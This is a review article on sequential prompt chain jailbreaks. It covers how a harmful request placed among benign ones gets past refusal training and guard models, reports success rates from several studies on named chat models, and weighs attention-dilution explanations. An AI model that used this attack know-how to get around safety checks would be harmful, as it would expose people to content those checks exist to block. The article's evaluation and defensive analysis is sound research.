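# Sequential prompt chains as a jailbreak, and the attention-based explanations of why they work

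## How a chat model reads a prompt, refuses, and is filtered

A sequential prompt chain is an ordered series of requests, one harmful and the rest harmless, that a user sends to a chat model in a single message. It is a kind of jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. Models that refuse the harmful request on its own have often answered it inside a chain. One proposed explanation is that the harmless requests (the benign items) draw the model's attention away from the harmful one (the harmful item). Attention here is a quantity researchers can compute from a model's internals, so they can test this explanation. Understanding those tests requires some knowledge of how a chat model processes text, where its refusals come from, and how researchers decide that a jailbreak has worked.

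### Tokens, layers and attention weights

A chat model is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token may be a short word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current chat models. The paper's English–German translation model used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. To write an answer, the model picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

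The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take in at once. It holds the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's latest message and the answer as it is generated. Special markers show where the user's turn begins and ends, but nothing in the architecture separates the requests within that turn, so a chain of five requests in one message reaches the network as a single run of tokens.

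Each token enters the model as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The original transformer had six layers in each of its two halves, and current models have dozens. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a second step transforms the vector at each position separately. Several heads (eight in the original) carry out the attention step in parallel. Each head has its own learned parameters, so different heads can pick out different relations between words.

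Within a head, every token gets a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update one position, the head takes that position's query and compares it with the key of each token up to that point, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A large result means a close match. The head divides each result by the square root of the key's length, turns the results into weights with a function called softmax, and outputs the average of the value vectors under those weights. For all positions together, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V and with d as the key's length, the formula is:

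Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The division keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors tend to give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores leave the softmax with a very small gradient, which makes training hard. Their keys had 64 entries, so they divided the scores by 8.

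Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, write the softmax out as a ratio:

weight on token i = exp(score of token i) / [exp(score of token 1) + … + exp(score of token n)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing each term by the sum of all the terms makes the weights add up to 1. For example, three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which total 11.11, so their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tokens after the reading position get a score of minus infinity, so their weight is zero.

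Hu and colleagues measure a stretch of text's attention share by adding up the attention weights on its tokens, read from the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the first token of its answer. The weights across the whole prompt always total 1, so added text competes with the rest for attention. Each head in each layer has its own set of weights, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 1,024 shares for the same stretch. Any claim that "attention" rose or fell therefore depends on which heads the researchers count and how they combine them.

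### How training teaches refusal

Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a huge body of text. At that stage it will continue almost any text, including a harmful request. They then train it on example conversations, and on comparisons in which people or another model rank several answers to the same prompt. Some of the prompts are harmful, and the preferred answer to those is a refusal. After enough examples, the network assigns high probability to the opening words of a refusal when a request resembles the harmful ones in its training data.

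All of this training adjusts the same layers and heads that produce every other answer. It adds no separate component that inspects the request and decides whether to refuse it. Researchers have found a direction in the model's internal activations whose strength tracks whether the model refuses (the refusal direction), but it is part of the same network. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), following earlier work, traces jailbreaks to the tension between two training objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. Both objectives apply at once when a message contains four requests the model should help with and one it should refuse.

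If refusal is a learned tendency, it should sometimes fail by chance, even without a jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested this by sending 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. When they drew one answer per request, none of their three scoring methods found a success. When they drew 100 answers per request, all 50 requests had at least one answer free of the usual refusal phrases, and for half of the requests a language model acting as judge scored the selected answer as harmful compliance. The 50% figure is uncertain because some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject, and nobody labelled them by hand. Even so, if refusal were a fixed rule, the model would refuse the same request every time. Nguyen and colleagues call this "probabilistic suppression rather than robust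 exclusion", which seems right, at least for a model of this age and size.

### One message through a deployed system

Operators therefore put further checks around the model. Suppose a user sends a chain of five requests, the fourth of them harmful.

The input filter checks the message first, using only the prompt. Some input filters measure how improbable the text is as language, which helps against strings of gibberish. Others are guard models, separate language models that developers have trained to label a prompt or a response safe or unsafe. Guard models vary widely in size. Luo and Han recommend two for when memory is limited, Prompt Guard 2 with 86 million parameters and WildGuard with 7 billion. If the filter labels the prompt unsafe, the system rejects it before it reaches the chat model. In Luo and Han's set-up, the label applies to the whole prompt, so the four benign items are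 accepted or rejected along with the harmful one. The filter also has to label the prompt without the chat model's answer, and the model would have refused many harmful-looking prompts anyway.

A message that passes goes to the chat model, which reads it along with the operator's instructions. This is the only one of the three places where the system can, as a normal part of answering, help with four items and decline the fifth. Operators can strengthen the model's tendency to refuse, for example by wrapping the user's text in a reminder to answer responsibly.

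The output filter runs last. It receives the finished answer and, in the pipeline that Luo and Han tested, the user's prompt as well. Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, can serve as the output filter, and WildGuard can filter either prompts or answers. An output filter can catch harmful content however the user disguised the request, because it checks the answer itself. But by then the model has already used computation to generate that answer, and a service that shows answers word by word must either hold the text back until the check is done or cut it off midway.

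Guard models can miss unsafe text or flag harmless text. Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe texts that a guard model labels unsafe, so a model that flags 85 out of 100 unsafe prompts has an unsafe recall of 85%. A filter that rejected everything would score 100%, so unsafe recall means little without the rate of false alarms on harmless text. Luo and Han measured that rate on 250 benign prompts from a test set written to be close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Two recent small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, refused none of them when unguarded. With two input guards, the system rejected 1.2%. With two guards before the model and two after it, any one of which could reject, the rate rose to 8.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and 7.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

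### How researchers measure attack success

The standard measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model complied. The name is slightly misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate usually counts requests rather than attempts, and that a request often counts as a success if any one of many attempts works. An attack that works 1% of the time on each independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. The paper cites a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same model, although the first had 392 answers per request to choose from and the second had one.

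The choice of test requests also affects the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities, a category in which an earlier study had reported success rates above 80%. They judged that only one clearly violated the provider's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

The cheapest way to judge whether a jailbreak worked is phrase matching, which counts an answer as a jailbreak if it contains no listed refusal phrase. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 phrases and a minimum length of ten characters, and could score some 215,000 answers at no cost. Phrase matching wrongly counts an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal. It also wrongly counts a refusal in unusual words, or any answer that doesn't address the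 request, as a jailbreak. The error from answers that don't address the request can be large. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data, and phrase matching gave it a success rate of 96.0% across three models, while a language model judging by stricter criteria gave it 2.7%. When they read the final answers from one of the models, 31 of the 50 had only translated the request back into English. Phrase matching would also count a chain as successful if the reply dealt with the benign items and silently skipped the harmful one, because that reply contains no refusal phrase.

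A language model as judge can at least look at what the answer says. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that the automated judges of its day significantly overstated jailbreak success compared with human judgments, and proposed scoring an answer by how much useful information it gives. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues used, the judge first decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5:

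score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0 and anything above 0.5 counts as a success, so an answer with middling marks of 3 and 3 just fails.

Studies disagree on how far to trust such judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. On a set of 400 answers, the best judge agreed with people 92.3% of the time, and a widely used classifier from the HarmBench benchmark agreed 88.3% of the time. Luo and Han labelled answers by hand and measured 82.0% agreement for the same classifier on undefended models and 90.0% on defended ones. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, found that the classifier scored close to the 50% expected by chance, with 45% on one model's answers to unmodified requests and 58% on another's.

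Much of the gap probably comes from which answers each team looked at. The audit labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removes the easy refusals and leaves the cases where judges go wrong. This selection can't explain the whole gap, because Mu's second set of 330 answers also left out refusals and the best judge still reached 95.2% accuracy there. Another judge in the same test had 85.5% accuracy, yet people rejected more than a third of the successes it reported. A judge's accuracy on one set of answers is therefore probably a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

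Human labels are the reference for all of this, but they are imperfect too. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a procedure in which four experts score each text independently, and a text is labelled harmful if all four agree that it is. Few teams can afford that at scale. Annotators also disagree: the three who labelled each of Mu's 400 answers reached 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators and automated judges may also use different criteria. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work, whereas a judge that looks for useful information might not flag the same answer.

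Chouldechova and colleagues show what judge errors do to the final number. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of true successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one answer per request, the rate that a study can expect to report is:

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the study would report a 60% success rate. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, and the study would report 46%. The distortion is worse when true success is rare. At a true rate of 5%, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 10% of failures as successes would report 14%.

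A judge may well also err at different rates on answers from the same model, depending on how the request was made. The answer to a chain is long and mostly harmless by design, while the answer to the bare request is often a short refusal. Unless someone has checked the judge's verdicts on both kinds of answer, some of the measured difference between a harmful request alone and the same request in a chain can come from the judge's errors.

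## What a prompt chain is and what tests of it found

A sequential prompt chain is a jailbreak that puts a harmful request in the same message as other requests that the model would normally answer. The attacker states the harmful request in full. Messages with several requests are also common in ordinary use. Companies that run many questions through a model often put several into one call, so that they don't pay to repeat the same instructions and examples for each question. Engineers call this batch prompting.

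Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, observed three kinds of response to such a message. Sometimes the model refuses all of it, sometimes it declines only the harmful item, and sometimes it answers everything. A developer would want the model to decline only the harmful item. Refusing the whole message is safe, but it leaves the harmless questions unanswered. A chain succeeds as a jailbreak only if the model answers the harmful item.

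### How chains differ from similar jailbreaks

Several other jailbreaks also surround a harmful request with extra text, or spread it out, and people easily confuse them with chains.

A chain is a series of questions in ordinary language, sent in one message without sample answers. These features distinguish it from three other kinds of jailbreak. In escalation over several turns, the user's later messages build on the model's earlier answers. *Profiling the Irrational Agent* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar name "sequential jailbreaks" for attacks over several turns. A many-shot prompt fills the context window with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, so that the model continues the pattern. An optimised suffix is a string of tokens, often gibberish, that an algorithm finds by searching for whatever makes a refusal less likely.

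An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent and leave the model to put them together. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model on such tasks. Both refused every harmful aim that they only had to retrieve from the text, but refused less reliably when they had to infer the aim from fragments. A prompt chain requires no such inference, so its success is more surprising.

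Kim and colleagues tested some of these boundaries on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A many-shot attack with 128 harmful demonstrations never succeeded. An attack that buries the request in long text succeeded on 40% of requests, with an average of 6,654 tokens per prompt. Chains succeeded on 55% with 906 tokens. The 15-point gap is only a little larger than chance could produce with 100 requests, but the chains were about a seventh as long. So length alone can't explain why chains work, at least on this model.

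### The study that named the method

Saiem, Shanto and colleagues (2024) named the sequential prompt chain in *SequentialBreak*. They posted the paper in November 2024 and published a revised version in July 2025 at the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics conference. They argue that a model focuses on some prompts in a chain and ignores others.

They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and placed each one in chains with three kinds of narrative: a series of questions and answers, a dialogue to complete, and a game with levels. They sent the chains to six models from 2023 and 2024, some open and some commercial, and two language models judged the answers. The main results are 72 success rates, six for each pairing of a model with a judge. Of these, 63 were 80% or higher, and the lowest was 16%.

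Every test used the same 100 requests, so a fall from 80% to 16% has to come from the model, the wording of the chain or the judge. Chance would move a rate of 80% by only about 8 points either way. The judge accounts for some of the variation. If both judges scored the same answers, the rates come in pairs, and because an odd number of rates (nine) fell below 80%, at least one set of answers must have scored 80% or more with one judge and less with the other. But a very low rate is probably due to a wording that works on one model and fails on another. An 80% success rate therefore applies to a particular wording on a particular model, not to chains in general.

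A fictional frame can work as a jailbreak without any benign items. DeepInception, an older attack, places a single request in a layered fictional scenario. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three open models, its success rates were 30%, 32% and 50% as judged by a language model using the StrongREJECT criteria, but a trained classifier found no successes. Some of the success that Saiem and colleagues measured could therefore come from the game or dialogue narratives and would remain without the harmless requests. To find out, they would have needed to test the same narratives with only the harmful item.

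### Missing controls in that study

The simplest control is to send the same requests alone. *Jailbroken* (2023) included the unchanged request among the 30 attacks it compared on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main text of *SequentialBreak* reports no success rate for unchanged requests. The control matters for older models because some of them answer harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues sent unmodified requests once each, Llama 2-7B complied with none. On Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, the judge using the StrongREJECT criteria counted 24% as successes and the classifier counted 4%. If a chain succeeded on 80% of requests on both models by the StrongREJECT judge's count, it would have added 80 percentage points on Llama 2 and 56 on Vicuna.

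The main text also reports no human judging. Both judges were language models, and the paper calls one of them GPT-4 in one place and GPT-4o, a different model, in another, so it's unclear which one produced half of the rates. Two automated judges are better than one, but both could make the same mistake, such as counting an answer as harmful because it continues the story, even if it contains nothing that would help anyone do harm.

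Saiem and colleagues also report that their chains, which need a single query, did much better than existing attacks. They allowed the rival methods only a few queries. The comparison is a fair test of what an attacker can do with few queries, but it is weak evidence about which attack is strongest, because some attacks work by revising a prompt over many rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues found that such limits can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 32 percentage points when it could get up to 25 answers and DeepInception could get one. When each could get at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also cut the number of parallel searches, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal. The claim that chains outperform other attacks therefore holds only for the query limits that Saiem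 and colleagues chose.

### Later tests on newer models

Kim and colleagues supply the missing control, and they do it on more recent models. They cite *SequentialBreak* but didn't rerun it. Their chains have no narrative at all: they simply place one harmful question alongside several benign ones. They used the same 100 JailbreakBench requests and another 313 from StrongREJECT, which is a set of harmful requests as well as a scoring method. Three of their six models are small and open, and three are commercial. Their success rates for the harmful requests, sent alone and in a chain, were:

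| Model | JailbreakBench, alone | JailbreakBench, in a chain | StrongREJECT, alone | StrongREJECT, in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 55.0% | 0.6% | 71.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.0% | 82.0% | 0.6% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.0% | 52.0% | 0.3% | 40.6% |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 0.0% | 66.0% | 0.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 53.0% | 0.6% | 59.1% |

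This is the best evidence so far that chains work. Requests sent alone almost never succeed on any model, so the chain must account for nearly all of the measured success. A fictional frame can't be the reason, because these chains have no story around them.

The rates on JailbreakBench are mostly lower than those Saiem and colleagues reported for the same requests. The two teams used different chains, judges and models, so the lower rates don't by themselves show that newer models resist chains better. No published test has run the 2024 chains on the 2026 models with the same judges, which leaves the size of any improvement unclear.

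The rates in the table also depend heavily on how Kim and colleagues built the chains. When they used a different kind of harmless question, success on JailbreakBench fell from 65% to 12% on Phi-4, but only from 52% to 42% on GPT-5.3-Chat. In another experiment, they varied the harmful item's position in the chain, and success averaged 41.3% on Llama-3.1 and 28.3% on Phi-4, against 55% and 65% in the table. The Phi-4 average was still well above the 0% for the same model when the requests were sent alone. The table's rates are therefore closer to what an attacker could get with a well-chosen chain than to what would happen if a harmful question appeared somewhere in an ordinary batch.

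Kim and colleagues also compared chains with seven other attacks. Chains had the highest average success rate on both test sets, 62.2% and 66.6%, but they led on only three of the six models. CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request, succeeded on 85% of the JailbreakBench requests with Gemini-3-Flash, compared with 53% for chains. JAIL-CON, which has the model work on two tasks at once, reached 88% on Llama-3.1. Most of the existing attacks fell to nearly 0% on the GPT and Claude models. Kim and colleagues write this of the existing attacks in general, but CodeChameleon still succeeded on 22% of requests with GPT-5.3-Chat, and JAIL-CON on 34% with Claude-4.6-Sonnet.

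Kim and colleagues judged the answers by a majority vote of three guard models and compared the verdicts with those of GPT-5.3. Agreement with another language model is weaker evidence than agreement with people. The reported success rates could be too high or too low. One of the guard models, Llama Guard 4, misses more harmful requests as a chain gets longer. If it also misses more harmful answers as they get longer, the real success rates could be higher than the table shows.

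A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't measure how much harmful content an answer contains. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) tested 13 other techniques on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3,312 test cases. Counting each answer as a success or a failure gave a success rate of 22.6%. Weighting the answers by severity, with credit for partial leaks, gave 52.7%. Chains could well produce partial leaks too, since a model working through a list may give each item, including the harmful one, only a few lines.

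In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, Tian and Tandon (2026) tested a related method on the same 100 JailbreakBench requests. They combined each harmful request with one to five benign tasks, then had a language model rewrite the combination as a single coherent query. This isn't quite a chain, because the harmful item is no longer a separate request. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 3% of the requests succeeded alone and 96% succeeded in at least one combined query. On a later version of the same model, the figures were 0% and 73%.

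Those percentages are not directly comparable with the ones in *SequentialBreak*, because they count a request as successful if any of up to 100 combined queries worked. Each request got only one try when sent alone. If every request were equally hard and every try independent, a success rate of about 3% per query would be enough to reach 96%, and 1.3% would be enough for 73%. The real averages are probably higher, because requests differ in difficulty, but they could still be far below the cumulative figures.

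The comparison also mixes two changes. Tian and Tandon sent the direct request once in its original wording, while the combined queries had both benign tasks and new wording. Sending 100 rewordings without benign tasks would have shown how much the benign tasks contribute. Rewording can also change what the query asks for. Tian and Tandon point out that a query meant to obtain instructions for fraud may end up asking for a general discussion of fraud. They found that with more benign tasks, the answers from several models carried out the original request less fully. They also judged success with the HarmBench classifier, whose measured accuracy has ranged from near chance to 90%. Their results support the general finding that compliance can rise when benign tasks are added, but they are weak evidence of how often any single message works.

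### What is unknown about current models

None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than the commercial models Kim and colleagues tested. The success rate of chains on such models is unknown, and results for other attacks suggest that it would be a mistake to assume the older rates still apply.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges found the answer harmful. A one-shot persuasion attack succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Claude Fable 5.1. These rates are low, but they vary widely even though all three models come from one developer, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest rate despite being an update of Claude Fable 5, which had the lowest.

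Differences between developers can be larger still. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) estimated that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break. Developers guard against these kinds of attacks with particular care, so the estimates may not apply to the fraud and disinformation requests that make up part of JailbreakBench.

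The rates for the models Kim and colleagues tested may also be out of date. They reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and any of the three could have changed its models or filters since.

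## The claim that benign text takes attention from the harmful request

Saiem and colleagues argue in *SequentialBreak* that their chains work because a model's attention mechanism gives too little priority to a harmful request among benign ones. Their main text reports no measurement of attention, so this explanation is a hypothesis for chains. Hu and colleagues propose more generally, for several kinds of jailbreak, that a model pays less attention to a harmful request as the surrounding text gets better at jailbreaking the model, until the model complies.

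For a prompt chain, the argument needs four premises:

1. The model refuses only if the harmful item gets enough attention.
2. Benign items take some of the attention that the harmful item would otherwise get.
3. Below some level of attention, the model doesn't start to refuse.
4. A model that doesn't refuse answers every item, including the harmful one.

The premise that benign items take attention from the harmful one follows almost directly from how softmax works. Researchers call the resulting fall in the harmful item's share of attention "dilution". The other premises are about how models refuse, and they could be false even if dilution occurs exactly as predicted.

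### How added text lowers the share

Suppose that one attention head reads a chain from the last position of the prompt. The harmful item has 20 tokens with a score of 2 each, and every benign token has a score of 0. After the exponential, each harmful token gets 7.39 times the weight of a benign one. Together, the harmful tokens contribute 147.8 to the sum that softmax divides by, and each benign token adds 1. The harmful item's share then depends on the amount of benign text:

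| Benign tokens | Harmful share with scores of 2 and 0 | Harmful share with equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 50% |
| 180 | 45% | 10% |
| 980 | 13% | 2% |

The harmful tokens keep the same scores throughout, so each still gets the same multiple of a benign token's attention. Only the amount of benign text changes. To hold an 88% share against 980 benign tokens, the harmful tokens would need a score of about 5.9 instead of 2. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the general rule that the gap between the scores of a few high-scoring tokens and the rest has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length for those tokens to keep a fixed share. In the example, the gap has to grow by 0.69 each time the benign text doubles.

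Real heads have biases that this example leaves out. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a bias towards the beginning and end of a text, regardless of content, and a tendency to put spare attention on the first few tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. A sink lowers the harmful item's share but also makes that share less sensitive to added text. If a sink contributed 1,000 to the sum in the example, the harmful share would fall from 12.7% with 20 benign tokens to 6.9% with 980, a drop of a little under half. Without the sink, the share falls to about a seventh of its starting value.

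*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that diluting attention with longer input does not necessarily affect a layer's output. If the benign tokens' value vectors add almost nothing to the head's output, dilution shortens the output vector without changing its direction. Transformers rescale their vectors between steps, which can undo the shortening. So the claim that a smaller share of attention weakens refusal also needs evidence.

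### Why a fall in share needs a control

Harmless passages lose some of their share of attention too. *LaPA²* (2025) defines dilution as the steady fall in the attention on a fixed-length opening passage as the whole text grows, and the definition doesn't refer to the passage's content. If a soup recipe request of the same length and with the same scores replaced the harmful item in the example, its share would also fall from 88% to 13%, but that wouldn't show that the model had overlooked the request. A fall in the harmful item's share therefore doesn't explain a jailbreak until researchers have compared it with something else.

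The most obvious comparison is between prompts of equal length. Hu and colleagues do this for optimised suffixes. The suffix has 60 tokens both before and after optimisation, so extra length can't explain a change in attention. The equivalent for chains would be to compare successful and unsuccessful chains with the same number of tokens.

Another control replaces the harmful request with a benign one. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) did this for roleplay prompts, pairing every harmful request with a benign one that had the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. If both requests lose the same share of attention in a chain, that loss can't by itself explain why the model stops refusing, though it could still matter if refusing requires more attention to the request than answering does.

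The third control is attention per token. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, calculate it for guard models as a ratio:

ratio = (attention on harmful text / its number of tokens) ÷ (attention on surrounding text / its number of tokens)

In the worked example, this ratio is 7.39 in every row of the table, although the share falls from 88% to 13%. The ratio stays the same if the benign text takes attention only because there is more of it. It should fall along with the share if the model gives the harmful item less priority, as Saiem and colleagues suggest, so measuring the ratio helps distinguish the two explanations.

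Length might also impair a model without any competition for attention. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, hid all the irrelevant tokens from the model's attention, and performance still dropped. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes whether hiding tokens is a sound control. On a task where the model had to find a four-digit code in a text of 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered one small model's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. Liu attributes this to the long gaps that hidden tokens leave in the position numbering, because the model never saw such gaps in training.

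This dispute probably matters little for chains of under 1,000 tokens, like those Kim and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B. At lengths of up to 4,000 tokens, neutral filler barely reduced accuracy in four of the five models Liu tested. Those models had to find a code, which is a different task from refusing a request, but length alone still seems an unlikely cause at that scale.

Chen and colleagues separated the effects of length and dilution. They placed harmful passages in neutral Wikipedia text and measured unsafe recall, the share of these passages that guard models still labelled unsafe. As the text grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, average recall fell by 51 percentage points. When they instead filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage, so that all of the text was harmful, recall fell by only 18 points. This control is imperfect because the copies also repeat the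 evidence of harm, which may hide some of the effect of length. But the gap is large enough to be good evidence that dilution matters for guard models in long texts.

### What kind of benign text should matter

Liu's experiment also gives a reason to doubt that a few benign questions would be enough. Liu kept the text's length and the code's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. When Liu used statements in the same format as the one with the code, some of which gave a different value for the same code, the accuracy of the model tested at the greatest lengths fell to between 11% and 21%. The contradictory statements caused almost all of the drop. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, statements that only shared the format had very little effect.

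The benign items in a chain have the same format as the harmful item, since all of them are requests, but they don't contradict it. If refusal worked like retrieval, the benign items should do little to disrupt it. The dilution account therefore requires refusal to be easier to disrupt than retrieval. That could well be true, because requests in the same message compete to be answered and stray statements don't, but nothing in Liu's results supports it.

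The same experiment gives more support to the premise that refusal has a threshold. On one model, accuracy barely suffered until the share of attention on the code, averaged over eight selected heads, fell to about 35%. Below that, performance worsened steeply. Refusal could fail just as abruptly. But Liu measured attention without altering it, so the finding is a correlation. The models also had at most 3 billion parameters.

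### The model still answers the harmful item

The main difficulty for the account is that the model answers the harmful item in a successful chain, so it can't have overlooked it. Saiem and colleagues counted only such answers as successes, because they gave their judges only the part of each response that answered the harmful item. Writing that part requires the model to draw on the item's tokens through attention. The item must therefore get enough attention for the model to answer it and, if the account is right, too little for the model to refuse it. Saiem and colleagues write that models "tend to ignore the harmful context" and yet respond to the harmful request, but they don't explain how both can happen.

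In Liu's task, a model that gave the code too little attention got it wrong. By analogy, a chain that drew attention away from the harmful item should make the model's answer to that item vague, mistaken or missing. This difficulty doesn't arise for guard models, because they only label a text and don't have to carry out the request in it. So evidence that dilution defeats guard models is weaker evidence that it defeats chat models.

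One possible reply is that refusing a harmful request and answering it depend on different attention heads. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) both report that models comply with more harmful requests when researchers disable a small number of heads. If those heads attend less to the harmful item while others still carry its content into the answer, the model could answer without refusing.

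If this reply is right, the harmful item's share of attention should fall in the heads that support refusal and stay roughly the same in the heads that supply the answer. Restoring that share in the refusal heads alone should bring refusals back. An average over all heads could miss this pattern.

Attention heads could also cause the failure without the model attending less to the harmful item. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal, and disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. If benign items make such heads more active, the model could stop refusing.

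The other main reply is that the model's attention to the harmful item may change as it answers. The model may pay the item little attention just before it starts to answer, and so not begin a refusal. This is the point at which Hu and colleagues measure the share of attention. The model may then attend to the item closely when it reaches that item in its answer.

Research on safety training makes it plausible that a model decides early whether to refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their versions from before that training and found that their predictions differed mostly over the first few tokens of an answer. On a test set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases. If an answer starts some other way, the safety training does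 much less to stop the rest of it.

On this view, the harmful item's share of attention should be low at the start of the answer and recover when the model reaches that item. Refusals should also come at the start and apply to the whole message. The prediction that they apply to the whole message is too strong for at least some models, because Kim and colleagues saw responses that declined only the harmful item.

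*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models are more likely to refuse when the marker that opens the assistant's turn is inserted again partway through an answer. This suggests a way to test whether chains succeed because of an early decision. If they do, inserting the marker just before the model reaches the harmful item should often restore the refusal, even though a few extra tokens hardly change the item's share of the text. That result would also weaken the case for dilution. A model that keeps going because it has already begun to help might answer the harmful item however it had divided its attention at the start.

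A rival explanation is that the model recognises the request as harmful, but this recognition does not lead it to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the internal states of three open models at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn. The states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and mainly by whether the model would refuse at the second. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak although the model still represented the request as harmful.

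Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar pattern in roleplay jailbreaks. They measured how much a model's internal states differed between harmful requests and matched benign ones, with and without the roleplay. When the jailbreak worked, the difference stayed strong at the request but weakened at the tokens that open the assistant's turn.

Neither study tested chains. If chains behave the same way, they can't work by keeping the model from detecting the harmful item. Dilution could still play a narrower role. The tokens that open the assistant's turn get their information about the request through attention, so the signal there could weaken if they attend less to the harmful item. Other steps in the network could weaken it too. To distinguish these causes in a chain, researchers would have to measure the signal at the end of the harmful item, since the user's message may well end with a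 benign one.

### What chain length and position show

*SequentialBreak* includes two tests relevant to this explanation, both using one kind of chain on two models, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. In the first, Saiem and colleagues varied the number of items in the chain. The success rate tended to rise with more items, from 57% to 78% on Llama 3 and from 65% to 94% on Gemma 2.

This result fits dilution, which predicts a rise, but it is weak support because a longer chain also has more story around the harmful item and more harmless tasks for the model to help with. Adding items also changes how far the harmful one is from the start or end of the prompt. A better test would compare chains with the same number of tokens but different numbers of items.

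The second test varied the harmful item's position in the chain, which leaves its share of the text roughly unchanged. If attention scores depended only on content, its share of attention would also stay about the same, and the success rate should hardly vary. Across the positions, the success rate ranged from 76% to 98% on Gemma 2 and from 2% to 80% on Llama 3.

The bias towards the beginning and end of a text could explain some of this variation, but not why position mattered so much more on one model than on the other. The two models might have different biases, which researchers could check by measuring each model's attention.

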